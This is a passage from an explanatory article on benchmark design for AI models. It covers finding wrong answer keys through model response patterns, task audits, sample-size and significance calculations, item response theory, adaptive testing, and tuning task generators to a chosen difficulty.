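Of the 200 items with the strongest evidence for d = 0, 95% had a wrong answer key, excluding items where the best answer was a matter of taste. Across all 874 items for which d = 0 fitted better, 81% had either a wrong key or no single best answer. These figures are uncertain because the judge, GPT-5.4, was also a language model and could make the same mistakes as the strong models, although it weighed arguments from models on both sides. Land and Bikel reviewed the most strongly flagged items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes judged a key correct when the item had no single best answer.

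A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models rejected the key, did almost as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. So most of the signal comes from strong models rejecting the key, and the curve adds a modest improvement. Both methods need a sizeable group of models. The curve's precision in the top 100 was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

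*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) flags items whose results have low or negative correlations with the rest, because if a benchmark measures a single ability, models that pass one item should be more likely to pass the others. Human reviewers checked the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks and found real faults in up to 84% of a benchmark's checked items. Some faults were in the grading rather than the answer key. For example, the grader for one arithmetic question accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The paper recommends using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, because models with similar training make similar mistakes and so add little independent evidence.

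### When a low limit means only that nobody can do it yet

A low d doesn't prove that a key is wrong. Land and Bikel note that the item may instead have no single right answer, or may be beyond the strongest models in the group. If every model fails an ordinary ledger item that asks for a number, a curve with d = 0 fits the results perfectly. A steep curve with d = 1 and a difficulty of b = 6, far above the ability of any model in the group, also fits almost perfectly. The two curves separate only near ability 6, where there are no models to test them.

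Multiple choice gives a little more information, because models that can't solve an item will sometimes guess the key. Land and Bikel left 27 items out of their fits because every generative model had contradicted the key. After inspecting them by hand, they judged that 22 had the wrong key and five had no clear best answer, so none was simply too hard. In one, the prompt asked for an implementation of a sorting algorithm, but the supposedly better response only described the algorithm in a sentence, with no code. If more than 100 models had guessed independently between two options, at least one would almost certainly have matched the key, whereas a hundred wrong answers would be unremarkable for a ledger item with thousands of possible answers.

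Models don't always guess at random, however. The science questions in GPQA Diamond, which experts wrote and checked, have wrong options that are meant to look plausible. Land and Bikel assumed that all its keys were correct, but the fit still favoured d = 0 for six of the 165 questions. Weaker models seemed to guess on these, while stronger ones chose the same tempting wrong option. This produces the same falling curve as a wrong key, so somebody has to solve the question to find out whether the key is wrong.

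### Audits of tasks and of failed runs

Another approach is to inspect a task's instructions, tests, reference solution and environment. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) did this for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 tasks in which coding agents make changes to real software projects and hidden tests grade the result. It repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which together make up 66% of the set.

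That total overstates how many tasks were unfair. For 228 of the repaired tasks, the main change was to the grading setup or environment, such as running only the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. Another 15 were reworded without fixing any defect. In 156 tasks, the tests required something the instructions omitted or contradicted, which is the clearest reason for a good solution to fail. In one, an agent had to report the name of an application whose name could not be read. The tests expected "Sample", but the instructions didn't say to drop the ending from "Sample.app".

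In the last round of repairs, Dan and colleagues audited the tasks in two ways. In the first audit, a language-model agent compared the instructions with the tests and the reference solution without running anything, and a person reviewed its findings. This flagged 161 tasks. In the second, four combinations of model and agent software attempted every task, and a language model read the failed runs and decided whether the agent or the task was at fault. This flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first audit had missed. Someone who only reads the files can easily overlook an unfair test, which comes to light once an agent's sound work fails it.

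Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking the flags. They rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks, most often because the flags wrongly claimed that the instructions gave away the solution. When they repaired a task's instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference solution had to solve the task from the new instructions alone. This directly checks whether the instructions are missing information. The Terminal-Bench screen does not include such a check.

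The repairs show that many of the zeros came from bad instructions, which would have made the frontier systems look considerably weaker. The engineers repaired the instructions for 27 tasks, 18 of which every configuration tested on the old version had failed. After the repairs, all the frontier systems solved 15 tasks. On the complete revised set, the best system, Claude Opus 5, solves 99.4%, and at least one frontier system solves each of the 642 tasks.

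In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tried to automate most of the human work. Their auditor, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7, reads a task's files and looks for faults in the instructions, environment and grading. It must judge whether most of five experienced developers, if given only the prompt, would reliably produce a solution that passes the tests. A task that is clear but very hard counts as sound. The auditor found major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and only minor issues in another 15.1%.

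The auditor raises some false alarms and misses some real faults. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major findings, or 91% counting partly correct ones. Wang and colleagues also compared a version of the auditor with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had made independently, and it found 14 of 21 issues, or 17 counting partial matches. The 25.7% is therefore a rough estimate, since false alarms inflate it and missed faults lower it. The sample that reviewers checked also came from only 12 benchmarks.

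Like Dan and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found more faults when the auditor could also read recorded runs. Across eight benchmarks, the share of tasks it rated as having a major issue rose by an average of 8.5 percentage points. Agents had passed many of the tasks it flagged, so the auditor was not merely blaming tasks for agents' failures.

### What each kind of audit can find

Reading the artefacts can reveal faults before any model has attempted a task, and it is the best way to find faults that make a task too easy, such as instructions that contain the solution or tests that check only part of it. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 56 tasks for these reasons. Examining only the tasks that every model failed would have missed them, and in a table of results they look like ordinary easy tasks. Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026), in *BioEVAL*, therefore had experts review 40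 bioengineering questions, drawn from those that models answered most accurately and least accurately, without telling the experts which were which. The experts flagged 21. There was no random sample for comparison, so the result doesn't show that questions at the extremes are worse than the rest.

Response patterns are better than reading at finding a wrong key in an item that looks fine. An auditor who reads a ledger item, its template and its stored answer of 35 won't notice the error unless they do the arithmetic. If the item is multiple choice, the results will show strong models agreeing on 25. The method takes almost no extra work once the models have run, and it applies to questions in fields where the designer has no expertise. But it works only when some models pass and others fail. It can't explain why every model scores zero on an open-ended question, and it tends to miss a fault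 that lowers every model's score by a similar amount, such as a server that fails at random.

One audit by Wang and colleagues is encouraging for generated benchmarks: it found major issues in only six (3%) of 200 tasks from Reasoning Gym, the collection of more than 100 generators. But a fault in a generator can recur in every item it produces. For example, the ledger template's confusion of "more than 30" with "at least 30" would carry over into any fresh set of items, though the designer can correct all of them by changing one line.

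## How do you measure whether a benchmark separates models?

A benchmark has a limited number of items, so two equally able models will rarely get exactly the same score. The benchmark separates two models only if the gap between their scores is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

Suppose a model can solve half of all the ledger items that the generator could produce at some setting, and it attempts 100 of them. It might get 46 right, or 53. The standard error measures this variation. For a true pass rate p and n independent items, it is

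√(p(1 − p) / n)

which here is √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so this model will usually score between 40 and 60%.

If a second model of the same ability attempts 100 different items, luck affects both scores. The squares of the standard errors add, so the standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 14 points. A gap of 10 points would therefore be weak evidence that one model is better, but in the invented results at d = 40 in the first section, neighbouring models were 18 to 20 points apart, which is more than luck would usually produce.

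A designer who is planning a benchmark has to ask for more than this. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, bad luck will push the observed gap below the threshold half of the time. For the observed gap to pass the threshold 80% of the time (80% power), the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. For a true gap of 5 points between two models near 50%, this gives

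n = 2.8² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

items for each model. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a general version of this formula and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

These numbers are valid only if the items are independent. If a generator asks for the final balance of all six accounts in each ledger, 100 ledgers give 600 questions, but a model that misreads one transfer may get several of them wrong. Miller measured this effect in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The correct standard error, which groups questions by passage, was about three times the one from the simple formula.

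### Comparing models on the same items

Luck in the choice of items matters less if both models attempt the same ones, because an unusually easy set raises both scores. The analysis then uses the difference between the models on each item. Suppose that only the better model solves 12.5% of the items and only the weaker one solves another 7.5%. They disagree on 20% of the items, and the gap is 5 points. Count an item as +1 if only the better model solves it, −1 if only the weaker one does, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.05 and the average square is 0.20, so the variance is 0.20 − 0.05² = 0.1975, and

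n = 2.8² × 0.1975 / 0.05² ≈ 620

This is well under half of the 1,570 items that separate sets would require. Fewer items are needed only because the models tend to get the same items right and wrong. If two models near 50% had unrelated successes, their results would differ on about half of the items, and using the same items for both would not reduce the number needed.

A disagreement rate of 20% is slightly optimistic for models at this level. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the variance of the difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is accuracy. At 50% accuracy the variance is about 0.25, which raises the number of items needed to about 780. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested this kind of calculation in simulations, where the recommended number of items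 gave between 79.6% and 82.7% power.

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass-or-fail results, counts only the items that one model passed and the other failed. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that passed. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which has 413 questions, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed and failed 39 that GPT-5.5 passed. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 21% of the time, so the two models' order on the leaderboard may be luck. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat GLM-5.2 by 57 to 27, and equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven once or twice in a thousand.

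Only two of the leaderboard's twelve neighbouring pairs were distinguishable at the 5% level, and even that count may be too high. If there were no true differences between neighbours, twelve independent tests would still produce at least one false alarm nearly half the time. After the simplest correction for this, only the gap between Sonnet and GLM remains significant. The leaderboard can therefore sort the thirteen models into groups but can't rank them all individually.

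A much smaller benchmark is enough when the gaps between models are large. On the 100 shared coding tasks of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 led Claude Fable 5.1 by 20.8 points, with a 95% interval of 16.9 to 25.3. Opus 5.5 also led GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, but the interval was −1.4 to 9.7, so the benchmark doesn't show which of the two is better.

A designer can also turn the formula around and ask how small a gap a given benchmark could detect. The answer is about 2.8 × √(disagreement rate / n). *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with 322 test items, uses a stricter 1% threshold, which raises the 2.8 to 3.42. Its five best fine-tuned systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of items, so the smallest detectable gap is 3.6 points. The largest gap among them is 2.8. (Two systems that disagree on 3.6% of items can't be more than 3.6 points apart, so nearly all the disagreements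 would have to favour one system.)

### More items or more attempts

A language model may pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Running each item several times and averaging the results reduces this randomness. In Miller's example, the items' pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two attempts per item cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, because the score still depends on which items were chosen.

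When a generator can produce new items, extra attempts are better spent on those than on repeating old ones. In Miller's case, a second attempt at each of 100 items reduces the variance by a third, while single attempts at 100 additional items reduce it by half. Repeated attempts make more sense when people wrote the items and cannot easily write more. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models' scores typically have to differ by 11 points to be significantly different if the analysis treats their results as unrelated. Pairing the results lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

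A few very hard tasks are not a good substitute for a large sample. Solving even one famous open problem would be impressive. But Wang argues that such a result is informative because it is so unlikely, which also means that most runs will fail and provide almost no information. Once several models solve some of the tasks, a benchmark of 50 hard tasks is as noisy as any other benchmark of 50 tasks.

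### Finding the items that separate models

A discriminability index gives a single figure for a whole benchmark, which tests on pairs of models don't. The index in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) is built on the average gap between all pairs of models. For the five invented ledger models, that average is 37 points at d = 40 and 1 point at d = 2.

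Their own example compares three models on two tests. On MATH 500, a set of 500 competition problems, GPT-4.1 scores 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. On one of their proof-writing tasks, they score 35%, 94% and 49%. The proof task spreads the models further apart and reverses the order of the top two. But writing formal proofs is a different skill from finding numerical answers, so the 45-point gap between Gemini and DeepSeek on the proof task doesn't show that MATH 500 misses a difference that large in mathematical ability. A wide spread is also weak evidence if it comes from few items.

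To improve a benchmark, a designer needs to know which items contribute to the spread. The simplest measure is the item-rest correlation, which compares success on one item with scores on all the others. Suppose the five ledger models score 12, 30, 50, 68 and 86% on the rest of the test, and two of them solve each of three items. If the two strongest models solve an item, its correlation is 0.86. If the weakest and the strongest solve it, the correlation is almost zero. If the two weakest solve it, the correlation is −0.88, which may indicate a wrong answer key. All three items have a pass rate of 40%, so the pass rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

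*EduArt* (2026), a benchmark of 871 art history questions, reports a nearly identical measure, in which the total score includes the item itself. It counts a correlation of at least 0.30 as good and one below 0.10 as poor. It found 684 good items, 88 fair and 59 poor. The correlation was undefined for the other 40 because every model answered them correctly. True-or-false questions had an average correlation of 0.245, compared with 0.514 overall, probably because weak models guess half of them right.

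A correlation is a single number for a whole group of models, but an item may separate strong models well and weak ones badly. Item information measures how much an item reveals about a model at a particular ability. An item is informative if the probability of passing changes quickly with ability and the result of a single attempt isn't too random. On the item response curve from the first section, the slope is aP(1 − P), and the variance of one pass-or-fail result is P(1 − P). Information is the square of the slope divided by the variance:

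information = a²P(1 − P)

An item gives the most information about a model when the model's probability of passing it, P, is 0.5. The information is then a²/4, where a is the item's discrimination. At P = 0.95 it is 0.0475a², or 19% of the maximum, so more than five such items are needed to match one that the model passes half of the time. Doubling a quadruples the information at the same P.

A benchmark separates models better at 50% accuracy than at 95%, even though the standard error is larger at 50%. On 100 items, the standard error is 5 points at 50% and only about 2.2 points at 95%, but the same improvement in ability also moves the score much less at 95%. With a = 1.5, an increase of 0.2 in ability adds about 7.5 points at 50%, or 1.5 standard errors, and about 1.4 points at 95%, or 0.65 standard errors.

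### One difficulty or many

A benchmark's total information is the sum of the information from its items. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about tests of how well people use AI, gives the usual approximation for the standard error of an estimated ability. It is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A designer can use this to decide whether to concentrate a benchmark's items at one difficulty or spread them across a range.

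Take two invented ledger benchmarks, each with 100 items and a = 1.5 throughout. In the narrow one, every item has difficulty b = 0. In the wide one, b is spread evenly from −3 to 3. The approximation gives these standard errors:

| Model's ability | Narrow benchmark | Wide benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

The values for negative abilities mirror these. At ability 0, the wide benchmark would need 2.3 times as many items to match the narrow one's precision, because many of its items are far too easy or far too hard for a model of that ability. The narrow benchmark remains more precise up to an ability of about 1.35, where a model passes 88% of the narrow benchmark's items. Beyond that, the wide benchmark is more precise. At ability 3, the narrow benchmark hardly works, because a model would pass all 100 items about a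 third of the time, and a perfect score puts no upper limit on the model's ability.

The narrow design therefore suits comparing models the designer already knows are similar, such as two versions of one system, while the wide design suits a leaderboard that has to cover small and large models, or last year's and next year's. A wide range helps only if it has items throughout, which the first section's mixture of d = 2 and d = 400 did not.

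### Hard questions that separate poorly

Making a benchmark harder does not always make it separate models better, though designers often make benchmarks harder for that reason. MMLU, a widely used set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, shows why. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) fitted item response curves to MMLU's questions, one subject at a time, using records from about 6,500 models.

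| Subject | Median difficulty b | Mean discrimination a | Items with a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school government and politics | −0.94 | 1.93 | 5 of 193 |
| Professional law | −0.19 | 0.42 | 667 of 1,534 |
| High school mathematics | 2.33 | 0.16 | 121 of 270 |

The ability scale in each subject has a standard deviation of 1 among the main group of models. If two models are one standard deviation apart, on either side of a question's difficulty, their chances of answering it correctly differ by about 68 percentage points with the average slope for government and politics, but by only about 7 with the average slope for high school mathematics. (The formula multiplies the slope, a, by an extra constant of about 1.7.) So the easy subject separated these models far better than the hard one. Difficulty doesn't fully explain this, since professional law was close to average in difficulty and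 also separated models poorly. Across all subjects, 3,697 questions had a slope of zero, which means that a more able model was no more likely to answer them correctly.

The method may explain part of the result. Most of the records give the probability that a model assigned to the correct option immediately after reading the question, with no chance to work through a calculation, so many models may have been guessing at the mathematics. The two-parameter curve also starts from zero, although guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time. It can only approximate a question that most models guess by being nearly flat. The models with binary records included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which are years old. A reasoning model that works out its answers might find the same mathematics questions easy, which would change the curves.

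Takayama and Shimizu stress that these values describe the questions together with the models that answered them. The same is true of a whole benchmark's reliability, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how consistently a set of items ranks a set of systems. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) calculated it for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Reliability was 0.994 across all 134 submitted systems, 0.722 across the top twenty and 0.475 across the top ten. McNemar's test could not distinguish any of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty. The tasks were the same in each calculation, but the best systems had become too similar for those tasks to rank reliably.

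Estimating the properties of single items also requires many models. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in an item's difficulty and discrimination fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error took four times as many models. Running the same model repeatedly makes its results less noisy but doesn't add another model. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* and found that the methods that can handle large benchmarks may give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there are few models or their abilities are unevenly distributed.

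*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* estimated item difficulties from 12 models, then repeated the analysis leaving out one model at a time. The new estimates had average correlations of at least 0.97 with the originals. This is somewhat reassuring, but each repetition kept 11 of the same 12 models, so it doesn't show whether 12 different models would give similar estimates. The result also covers only difficulty, and discrimination may be much less stable. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared discrimination across translations of the same school mathematics problems and found an average correlation of only 0.10. The paper attributes this to the wording of each version, although noisy estimates would also lower the correlation.

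### Signal and noise during training

Developers often have to choose between training datasets by training a small model on each and comparing the models' benchmark scores. A benchmark is useful for this only if its ranking of the small models predicts the ranking of larger models trained on the same datasets. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested which benchmarks meet this condition and whether a simple statistic could identify them.

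They define signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models trained with similar amounts of computing, divided by the group's average score. Noise is the standard deviation of a model's scores over the last few checkpoints, or saved versions, of its training run, divided by the average of those scores. Suppose small models trained on different datasets score between 30% and 42% on the ledger, averaging 36%, and a typical model's score has a standard deviation of 1 point between checkpoints. Signal is then 12/36, noise is 1/36, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 12. If the standard deviation were 4 points, the ratio would be 3, and the order of two models could easily depend on when training stopped.

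Heineman and colleagues tested whether models with 60 to 750 million parameters could predict which of two training datasets would be better for a model with 1 billion. They compared pairs drawn from 25 datasets and measured decision accuracy, the share of pairs on which the small and large models agreed. Across benchmarks, decision accuracy had a correlation of 0.791 with the signal-to-noise ratio, so the ratio accounts for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated with decision accuracy, because a benchmark separates models only when the spread of their scores is large relative to how much the scores fluctuate.

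A smaller benchmark can also have a higher signal-to-noise ratio. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's subjects by this ratio and found that the top 16 together had a higher ratio than the full set and raised decision accuracy by 2.6%. They suggest that a low ratio may also indicate faulty questions, since 10 of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because about seven would be expected there by chance.

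The researchers got a larger improvement by measuring how much probability a model assigned to the text of the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers. This raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming problems. Two small models may both fail nearly every problem while one still assigns more probability to the correct answers, so this score can provide information even from problems that are too hard for both. However, it requires access to the model's probabilities and is difficult to apply to models that reason at length before answering.

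These results all come from models during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and most of the models were tiny by current standards. So the results don't establish that the ratio predicts how well a benchmark ranks finished frontier models. The noise measure also uses a fixed set of items. A 30-item benchmark could have a high ratio and still rank the models differently if the designer drew another 30 items, so the ratio doesn't replace the sample-size calculation.

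### Choosing items to suit the model

A wide benchmark wastes many of its items on each model. Fluid Benchmarking (Hofmann et al.) avoids this by choosing items during the test. It starts with an estimate of the model's ability and picks the item that is most informative at that level. After each answer, it updates the estimate and picks again. On the ledger, a model would get a harder item after passing a medium one and an easier item after failing it. The final score is the estimated ability, not the share of correct answers.

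Hofmann and colleagues fitted the item curves to results from 102 models, then tested the method on six benchmarks, using pretraining checkpoints of six other models. They compared it with ordinary accuracy on randomly chosen items, measuring rank error and fluctuation. Rank error is the difference between a model's ranks on two benchmarks of the same skill. Fluctuation is the total up-and-down movement of the score during training, divided by its net change, so a steady climb would give about 1.

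| Items used | Method | Rank error | Fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Random items, accuracy | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| 50 | Random items, estimated ability | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| 50 | Fluid Benchmarking | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| 500 | Random items, accuracy | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| 500 | Fluid Benchmarking | 8.3 | 4.9 |

With 50 items, scoring by ability accounts for most of the reduction in rank error, and the choice of items accounts for most of the reduction in fluctuation. With 500 items, the advantage in rank error nearly disappears, but scores still fluctuate about half as much. As a side effect, the method also avoids most mislabelled questions, because they tend to have low discrimination and therefore provide little information. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

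The number of items can vary too. In one training run, the researchers stopped each test once the standard error fell below the typical gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

In adaptive testing, two models may answer largely different questions, so comparing them depends on the fitted curves being right. The curves also can't distinguish between items that none of the 102 models used to fit them solved, because all of those items get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model would soon reach those items, and the method would have no basis for choosing among them. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the curves regularly with newer models.

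Using a generator adds another problem, because a new ledger item has no record of which models solved it. The designer can calibrate a fixed pool of items and choose from that, but the pool may leak into training data. Or the designer can assume that all items generated with the same settings have roughly the same curve, which works only if the settings control how hard the items are for models.

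## How is a task generator tuned to a chosen difficulty?

Designers tune a generator by trial and error because they can't determine the pass rate from the settings alone. They pick a reference model and a target pass rate, such as 25%. Then they choose settings, generate a batch of items and measure the model's pass rate on them. They make the settings harder if the rate is too high or easier if it is too low, and repeat with new batches until the rate falls inside an accuracy band, a range around the target that they fixed in advance.

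In the first section's invented ledger results, Model 3 solved 50% of the items at d = 40. If Model 3 is the reference model and the target is 25%, with a band from 15 to 35%, those items are too easy. In the first round, the designer doubles d to 80 and generates 100 items, and Model 3 solves 14, just below the band. The pass rate fell by 36 points over 40 transfers, or 0.9 points per transfer, so a straight line through the two results crosses 25% at about d = 68. In the second round, the designer generates 100 items at d = 68. Model 3 solves 27, which is inside the band, so the designer can stop.

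The straight line is a guess at the shape of the curve, which the second batch tests. But the method does need the pass rate to move in a predictable direction when a setting changes. This is probably true of d, but it's less clear for the ledger's other setting, the number of irrelevant transfers. If d stays at 68 and more transfers become irrelevant, the model has fewer updates to get right but more distractions to ignore.

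Different settings can also give the same pass rate. Model 3 might solve 25% of items with 68 transfers that all matter, and 25% of items with 150 transfers, 110 of them irrelevant. The first kind mostly tests long calculation, and the second tests whether a model can find the transfers that matter. The target pass rate doesn't determine which kind to use, so the designer has to decide what the benchmark should measure.

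### Tuning 15 kinds of puzzle

Choi and colleagues used this loop for NOLLI, their benchmark of 15 puzzle types. Ten types exist in both English and Korean and five only in Korean, for a total of 25 tasks. Each task has Easy, Medium and Hard tiers of 100 items each. A solver checked every item, and the generator discarded any candidate without exactly one answer, so low scores in the Hard tiers don't come from missing or ambiguous solutions.

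The reference model was Gemini 3 Flash at medium reasoning effort, a compromise between ability and cost. The targets were 75, 50 and 25%, each with a margin of 10 points either way, and neighbouring tiers had to be at least 10 points apart. Choi and colleagues adjusted the generators' settings rather than hand-picking items that Gemini had failed, which would have biased the benchmark against that model.

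They tuned 51 of the 75 tiers directly, adjusting each one until it landed in its band. The other 24 tiers are the Korean versions of eight puzzles, such as Sudoku, whose logic doesn't depend on the language. They copied the English settings for these unchanged, so that English and Korean scores would be comparable. Of the 24, 21 landed in band anyway, for a total of 72 out of 75. The other three were too easy by 2, 3 and 7 points.

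Many of the settings that worked would have been hard to find by making items bigger. Size did not rise with difficulty in 7 of the 15 types. Harder Sudoku puzzles use the same 9 × 9 grid but start with 33 cells filled in instead of 41. In the English Cipher puzzles, the text to decode shrinks from 20–24 letters to 6–10, but it has two layers of encryption instead of one, and accuracy falls from 75% to 23%. Yacht Dice asks for the best way to assign twelve dice rolls to scoring categories. The greedy strategy comes within 8 points of the best total in the Easy tier but falls at least 30 points short in the Hard tier. A ledger designer could do something similar by holding d fixed and making more of the transfers conditional.

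### Do the tiers mean anything to other models?

Choi and colleagues compared the tiers on 12 other models that scored above 3% overall, using 25 tasks for each model. In 255 of the 300 model-task pairs (85%), accuracy fell from Easy to Medium and again from Medium to Hard. If the tiers were unrelated to difficulty for other models, this order would occur only about one time in six.

More than half of the 45 exceptions were ties. For example, Qwen3.5-27B solved no Korean Cipher items in any tier. Others were reversals, such as on the Kinship puzzles, where Claude Opus 4.8 solved 59% of the Easy items, 54% of the Medium ones and 77% of the Hard ones. The hardest tier for Gemini 3 Flash was therefore the easiest for Opus. Opus may have ignored the extra dialogue in the Hard items and benefited from their shorter chains of relations, though nobody has tested this.

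The order of the difficulty tiers carries over to other models much better than the pass rates do. Gemini 3 Flash averages 52% over the benchmark by design, while GPT-5.5 averages 85% and Qwen3.5-9B averages 33%.

To test how much the choice of reference model mattered, Choi and colleagues retuned four tasks with Qwen3.5-27B and then with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and reached the same bands with both. When all three models attempted the eight retuned tasks, seven tasks kept their order from Easy to Hard for every model. The exception was the Korean Cipher tuned on DeepSeek, where Qwen scored 11%, 18% and 0%.

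The pass rates changed much more. DeepSeek solved 82, 55 and 21% of the English Cipher tiers tuned on it, but Gemini solved 73, 11 and 6%. DeepSeek's Medium tier was therefore harder for Gemini than a Hard tier is meant to be. A label such as "Medium" means little without the name of the reference model.

Another weakness of aiming for a pass rate is that a tier can hit a target of 50% without containing any items of middling difficulty. When Choi and colleagues retuned Korean Cipher, they mixed in much simpler items, in which the text is only reversed, because Qwen had solved none of the original ones. Qwen solved 92–98% of the reversed items, which made up 80% of the Easy tier, 54% of Medium and 27% of Hard. Its pass rates on the three tiers were 75, 53 and 25%, almost exactly on target. But most of the items were either nearly certain or nearly impossible for Qwen, like the first section's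 mixture of ledgers with d = 2 and d = 400.

### How precise is a ten-point band?

With 100 items, the standard error of a pass rate near 50% is 5 points, so a band of 50% ± 10 points extends only two standard errors in each direction. A tier with a true pass rate of exactly 50% will score inside the band about 96% of the time. But a tier with a true rate of 60% will also score inside it slightly more than half of the time, and one with a true rate of 65% about one time in six. If a designer tries three settings that each have a true rate of 65%, the chance that at least one scores inside the band is about 43%.

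NOLLI's labels make its difficulty tiers look more exact than they are. Gemini solved 58% of the Medium items in English Yacht Dice, which is within the Medium band, but the 95% interval for the true rate is about 48% to 68%.

New items are a fairer test because nobody adjusted the settings to suit them. Choi and colleagues generated 50 new items for each of 24 tiers across eight of the tasks and ran Gemini 3 Flash again. All eight tasks kept their order, and 20 of the 24 tiers stayed in band. The other four missed by 1, 2, 5 and 7 points.

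Four misses out of 24 is not much worse than perfect tuning would produce. With only 50 items, a tier whose true rate is on target still misses a ten-point band 10–12% of the time, so two or three misses would be normal. The check suggests the settings control difficulty fairly well for this model, but it can't rule out errors of several points in any single tier.

### Letting a language model choose the settings

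Tuning by hand becomes slow when a generator has many settings that affect one another. In *Automating Benchmark Design*, Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025) gave this job to a language model. Their method, BeTaL (Benchmark Tuning with an LLM-in-the-loop), uses a designer model to propose settings and a reference model to test them. It works as follows:

1. The designer model gets a description of the task, the settings and their allowed values, the target pass rate and a summary of the earlier rounds. It proposes a value for each setting.
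2. A program checks that the values are allowed. If they are not, it asks again, and if necessary it moves the values into the allowed range.
3. The generator produces a small batch of items with answers.
4. The reference model attempts the batch. The program calculates the gap, which is the distance between the pass rate and the target.
5. The program adds the settings and the pass rate to the summary, and the next round begins. After ten rounds, it returns the settings that had the smallest gap.

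Dsouza and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In the arithmetic task, the model had to find a sequence of operations that turns one number into another. In the spatial task, it had to track particles on a board while both moved and rotated. The third task was the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers. The reference model was o4-mini, and the targets were 25, 50, 75 and 90%.

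The spatial task has 14 settings, including the size of the board and the number of each kind of move. The designer models typically started with high values, then used the feedback to lower them when the target called for easier items. They were especially quick to cut the number of board moves, which make items harder because moving the board also moves every particle on it.

After each search, Dsouza and colleagues generated a larger set of new items using the chosen settings and measured the gap again. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points, first during the search and then on the new items.

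| Designer model | Arithmetic | Spatial | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.8, then 9.0 | 0.4, then 5.3 | 5.3, then 13.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12.5, then 11.8 | 3.8, then 7.4 | 5.0, then 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 4.2, then 8.3 | 1.4, then 5.0 | 3.9, then 10.3 |

The paper's headline range of 5.3 to 13.2 points comes from the new items with GPT-5 as the designer. Part of these gaps is measurement noise. The new sets had 75 arithmetic, 500 spatial and 50 airline items, so even with perfect settings, chance would produce average gaps of about 4, 1.5 and 5 points, respectively.

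Dsouza and colleagues describe the gaps as two to four times smaller than those of other methods. The advantage is smaller against their random search, which half the time tries variations on settings that have already come close to the target. Random search had gaps of 13.1, 8.4 and 21.3 points on new items, and the gaps for BeTaL with GPT-5 were about a third smaller. They ran each experiment only three times, and the 95% interval around the 5.3 points is ±12.8. The language model probably helps, but the results don't establish by how much.

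A search can't reach a target difficulty that none of the available settings can produce. The spatial and airline tasks missed by the most at the easiest target, 90%, perhaps because even their simplest versions were hard for o4-mini. On the airline task, BeTaL missed easy targets by up to about 16 points with settings chosen by people, and by up to 24 points when Dsouza and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 invent the settings. With the invented settings, it still came within 2 points of some of the harder targets.

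### Why the best setting in a search looks too good

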